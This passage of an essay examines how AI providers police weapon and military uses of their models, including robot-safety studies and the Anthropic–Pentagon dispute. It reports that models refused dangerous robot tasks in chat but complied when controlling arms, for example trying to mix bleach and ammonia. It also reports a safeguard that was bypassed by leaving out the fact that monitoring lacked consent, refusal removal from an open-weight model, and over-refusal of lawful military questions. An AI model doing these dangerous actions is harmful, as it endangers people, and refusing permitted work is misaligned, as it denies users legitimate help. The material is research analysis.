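Providers could test their customers' products instead of waiting for a suspicious request. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) did this from outside OpenAI with custom GPTs, chatbots that people configure with their own instructions and publish in OpenAI's store. They sent five direct requests to each of 782 chatbots and had a language model judge the answers against OpenAI's policies. The model's judgments matched a person's labels on 97.5% of the 40 answers used to check it.

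Of the chatbots, 58.7% gave at least one answer that broke the policy. The rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. These rates do not show how often ordinary users get forbidden answers, because the researchers asked for such answers and a chatbot failed after one violation. OpenAI's unmodified GPT-4 gave the same overall result in 93% of the comparisons, which suggests that most failures came from the underlying model rather than the customers' instructions.

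One chatbot helped write monitoring software for a network administrator but refused when the request said that the people being monitored had not consented. It helped again when the request didn't mention consent. A rule based on purpose is easy to satisfy if leaving out such details counts as having a good purpose.

The researchers sent their evidence to OpenAI, which replied after five days and asked them to report each chatbot through a public form. Two weeks later, seven of the chatbots were gone. The evaluation cost about $10, so the cost of testing was not the obstacle. But this kind of test works because a chatbot's prohibited output is text that anyone can read. A tester who sends questions to the software controlling a motorised mount does not learn what is attached to the mount.

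### When the reply is a movement

Even when the model can see the scene, it may not respond to the danger. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five unsafe tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a screwdriver into a toaster. They requested each task in text, through program code and through direct control of a simulated robot with cameras.

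The models refused 73% of the text requests, but only 25% when they wrote code for the robot and 19% when they controlled its grippers. It made no real difference to tell the controlling models what the objects were, so the drop was not simply due to a failure to recognise them. On a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they set the position of the grippers, and three models refused 41% of 252 trials in which they set the angles of the joints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

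In some trials the models mistook the objects for something harmless, and in others they identified the objects but missed the danger. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour the two chemicals together in 18 of those 21. No model mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion in any of the 174 runs in which it complied with the burner task, although the same models had raised these dangers in text.

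The study is small, with one wording for each task, and one of its five tasks, stabbing a doll, harms nobody. But the other four are ordinary household accidents. For a provider, then, a customer's assurance that the model refuses dangerous requests in chat is weak evidence of what it will do when it controls a robot arm. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) similarly reports that 72 models complied with an average of 54.4% of 270 harmful instructions for simulated medical robots.

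These results strengthen the case for the independent safety limits that Anthropic's policy requires, even though the provider cannot easily check that the customer has installed them.

### Legitimate requests that get blocked

Safeguards also stop people with good reasons. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that soldiers might ask. Of 31 publicly available models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for the military, and the veterans deliberately wrote questions that a model was likely to refuse. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often models refuse soldiers in general.

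*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another test based on military rules, found almost no refusals by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, but some smaller models refused lawful questions, apparently because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Filters that react to vocabulary would also have trouble with farm machines such as the SharpShooter weed sprayer.

A blocked user can rephrase a question or use another tool if the company explains what happened. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic would start notifying people when it refused or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Notice matters more when a model runs a machine, because an unexplained change in the model's behaviour could be dangerous. A company that bans a customer who runs machines this way should also consider what the equipment will do when the replies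 stop.

### Models that run out of sight

All these tools work only if requests pass through the provider's servers. An open-weight model can run on the user's own computer or on the machine it controls (edge deployment). The developer then receives no text, images or account details, so it cannot block requests.

Refusals trained into the model offer some protection, but users can remove much of it. FitzGerald and colleagues reduced the refusal rate of a military version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b from 96.7% to 29.0%. The licence may still forbid weapons, but the developer will probably learn of a violation only if a journalist, an investigator or a captured machine reveals it.

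Open models were generally weaker in Anthropic's drone tests. Kimi K3 hit the parked car on only 15% of launches but dropped its weights accurately on 83% of flights over a fixed mark. Anthropic warns against mistaking the gap between open and closed models for safety. The company sells closed models, so it has an interest in that argument, but its threat cases support the warning. The Chinese researcher who modelled attacks on Taiwan ran a second model on a private network alongside Claude, and the Russian programmers were building a small language model into their drones. The biology platform used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

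The developer of an open model therefore has to do most of its checking before release, when it can test what the model can do and decide whether to publish it. After that, enforcement depends on people who can see the hardware, such as manufacturers, repair shops, customs officers and the police.

Closed models have part of the same problem. If a customer installs a nozzle-aiming program that Claude wrote and later replaces the nozzle with a gun, Anthropic will receive no new request that reveals the change.

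## Who decides what the line means when the customer is a military?

AI companies' general policies would rule out much of the daily work of armies and intelligence agencies, so the companies agree on separate terms with some governments. These exceptions cover the customers most likely to connect a model to a weapon, who are also hard to supervise because much of their work is secret.

### Special terms for governments

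*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the terms Anthropic gave the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026 Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

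Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the models. A monitor in Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

OpenAI decides case by case whether to approve national security work. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* compares the process to common law, in which judges' decisions gradually clarify a general rule. Courts publish their decisions, but OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company, so an outsider cannot check whether it treats similar requests alike.

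OpenAI's principles rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". However, OpenAI does not categorically refuse work on targeting, and a person does not have to approve each action as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and other constraints. For example, an officer might tell a weapon to attack any enemy tank in one valley for two hours. OpenAI could approve that weapon, even though the definition that experts adopted in Geneva in September would probably class it as autonomous because the officer chose only a category of target.

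### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for restricting Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare and in surveillance. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that the law on surveillance had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

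A military operation had also made the Pentagon suspicious of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about an operation abroad had raised "material doubts" about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

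On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's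 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
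| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after the decision |
| Effect | Set this designation aside, and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Left this designation in force |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found the government's evidence thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government first argued that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, then backed away from that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining reason was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

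Lin also noted that after the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here", which would be odd if it feared sabotage. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another supplier.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court came to the opposite conclusion under the 2018 act. The act defines a supply chain risk as the possibility that somebody will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or disrupt its function, among other things. The case depended largely on whether "manipulate" implies a bad motive.

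Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that it doesn't. He took "manipulate" to mean roughly "control skilfully", and "deny" to mean "decline to allow". On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it so as to deny a function, however good the company's reasons. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes his summary that Anthropic's classification depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

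Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch". Katsas answered that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train. He added that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. In the California case, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

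In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggested to her that Congress was concerned with subversive acts carried out by deception. She did not think Congress meant to include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

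The majority in effect made the act a consequence-based rule, while Henderson read it as intent-based. The majority's reading has a practical advantage, since a military unit whose software stops mid-operation is in the same danger whether the supplier is hostile or cautious. The majority can also point out that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But its reading covers far too many companies. Many software companies can enforce limits on how customers use their products, and under this ruling only the act's other conditions and the secretary's restraint keep them from being supply chain risks. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, is an interested party, but it makes a good objection that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about ordinary licensing terms.

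The difference between the two laws explains only part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which defines the risk more narrowly. But the two courts also applied the First Amendment to many of the same events and disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

Katsas relied on the order of events, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025 and acted against it only when negotiations failed. Lin's case covered more of the government's conduct. A failed negotiation can explain why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but it is much harder to see why the Pentagon would require a contractor to stop using Claude for non-military work.

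On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), and that an American company has received less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organisations. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. Since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three other major cases.

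### A limit based on where the model runs

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are close to the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

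OpenAI tries to keep its models out of autonomous weapons partly by restricting where the models run, a limit that doesn't depend on the actuator, the user's intent or the harm. The Pentagon may use the models only through the cloud, on servers where OpenAI runs its own safety systems. OpenAI does not supply them for edge deployment, which would put them on a drone or another device. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment, and that the contract therefore cannot permit them.

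A limit on where the model runs is easy to check, because OpenAI knows whether it has handed over a copy. The limit also keeps requests passing through systems that OpenAI can monitor and update, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. China's draft export controls also depend on where a model is installed.

The argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio link, or that must react faster than a distant server can answer. But it does not cover every weapon. STS 3D's rifle mount turned and fired on directions from an OpenAI model that ran in the cloud. An army could connect a gun at the gate of a base to a data centre by cable, which jamming would not affect. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, wherever its software runs.

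Before a weapon is launched, a cloud model could also rank targets or write the flight software, leaving a simpler program on the drone to find the target and steer. In Anthropic's simulator tests, models wrote programs that flew drones into vehicles. Under OpenAI's agreement, the model that wrote such a program would have stayed in the cloud. The Pentagon could also put OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on a drone without using the agreement.

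OpenAI replies that it relies on more than location. It has kept full control of its safety systems, including classifiers it can update, and engineers and researchers with security clearance will be involved. It is confident that these measures, together with the contract and existing law, make use in autonomous weapons impossible. They should make such use harder to hide, but dual-use code is as hard for a classifier to judge here as anywhere else.

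The contract's wording is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons "independently", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, and American diplomats in Geneva denied that "human control" is a legal standard. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that nothing currently requires human control, so the clause has no effect. OpenAI could answer, plausibly, that both sides understood the directive's requirement as a form of human control, but the published text doesn't say so.

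The next sentence of the contract requires rigorous testing before anyone deploys AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". That is sensible, but would be largely unnecessary for autonomous weapons if the agreement already made their use impossible.

OpenAI also says that later changes to government rules would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in the sentence about testing, but the clause on human control has no date. On an ordinary reading, "Department policy" in that clause could mean whatever the policy is when somebody uses the system, and the Pentagon writes that policy itself. OpenAI could fix this by adding a date to the clause.

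OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms within days. Terms announced on 2 March bar "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The added text is firmer than the weapons clause, but it prohibits only intentional surveillance. Amodei had warned the Pentagon about a different danger, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

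US official Jeremy Lewin said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI's prohibition is looser than Anthropic's was, but if its systems work as it describes, OpenAI can detect violations much better than Anthropic, which had almost no means of doing so.

OpenAI's control over the model also makes the supply chain ruling look odd. The company can change its classifiers during the contract and end it if the Pentagon breaks its terms. Under the majority's definition, that would seem to make OpenAI at least as great a risk as Anthropic, which could not alter Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified systems. The main difference is that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

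### The case for the government and the case for the supplier

AFPI, a think tank allied with President Trump, filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Voters, who can remove a president, have no say in who runs Anthropic. If a dozen suppliers each had their own list of forbidden missions, a commander would have to consult a dozen contracts and might learn what a disputed clause meant only after an operation had begun.

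The appeals court majority made a similar point, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). OpenAI largely agrees in its principles, provided the government is accountable and respects the rule of law.

The best argument for letting the supplier decide is that it knows how its product fails. Anthropic has tested Claude and knows many of the ways it fails. In an email to the Pentagon on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. In comparing liability and regulation, Shavell also gives weight to which side knows more about a risk. A manufacturer that says its mount cannot reliably tell soldiers from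 civilians is giving technical advice, and a careful buyer would want to hear it. The buyer may still know more about the alternatives, such as a tired gunner or an older automatic weapon.

The argument about surveillance is more political. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups that supported Anthropic, told the court that existing law does not deal adequately with AI surveillance. If they are right, a limit to "lawful" uses allows too much surveillance. Closing gaps in the law is normally a job for Congress, so it is fair to object to a company doing it by contract. But Congress had not closed those gaps, and Anthropic was declining to sell something, which private firms may ordinarily do. It was not trying to stop the Pentagon from buying the same service elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

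Each side can have much of what it wants if a supplier may refuse a use before signing and the government may then choose a different supplier. The government has a legitimate interest in knowing that a supplier will not add restrictions in the middle of an operation, and a contract can protect that interest by fixing the limits in advance and requiring notice before changes. Penalising the supplier's unrelated business goes much further and discourages other companies from giving honest warnings about their products.

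Suppliers' refusals are not a reliable safeguard, however, because companies change their minds. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or other technologies mainly meant to injure people. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its AI principles, along with a promise not to develop AI for surveillance that violated international norms. Google now promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and two of its senior executives argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. The employees who had campaigned for the 2018 promise could not make Google keep it, because it was not a contract.
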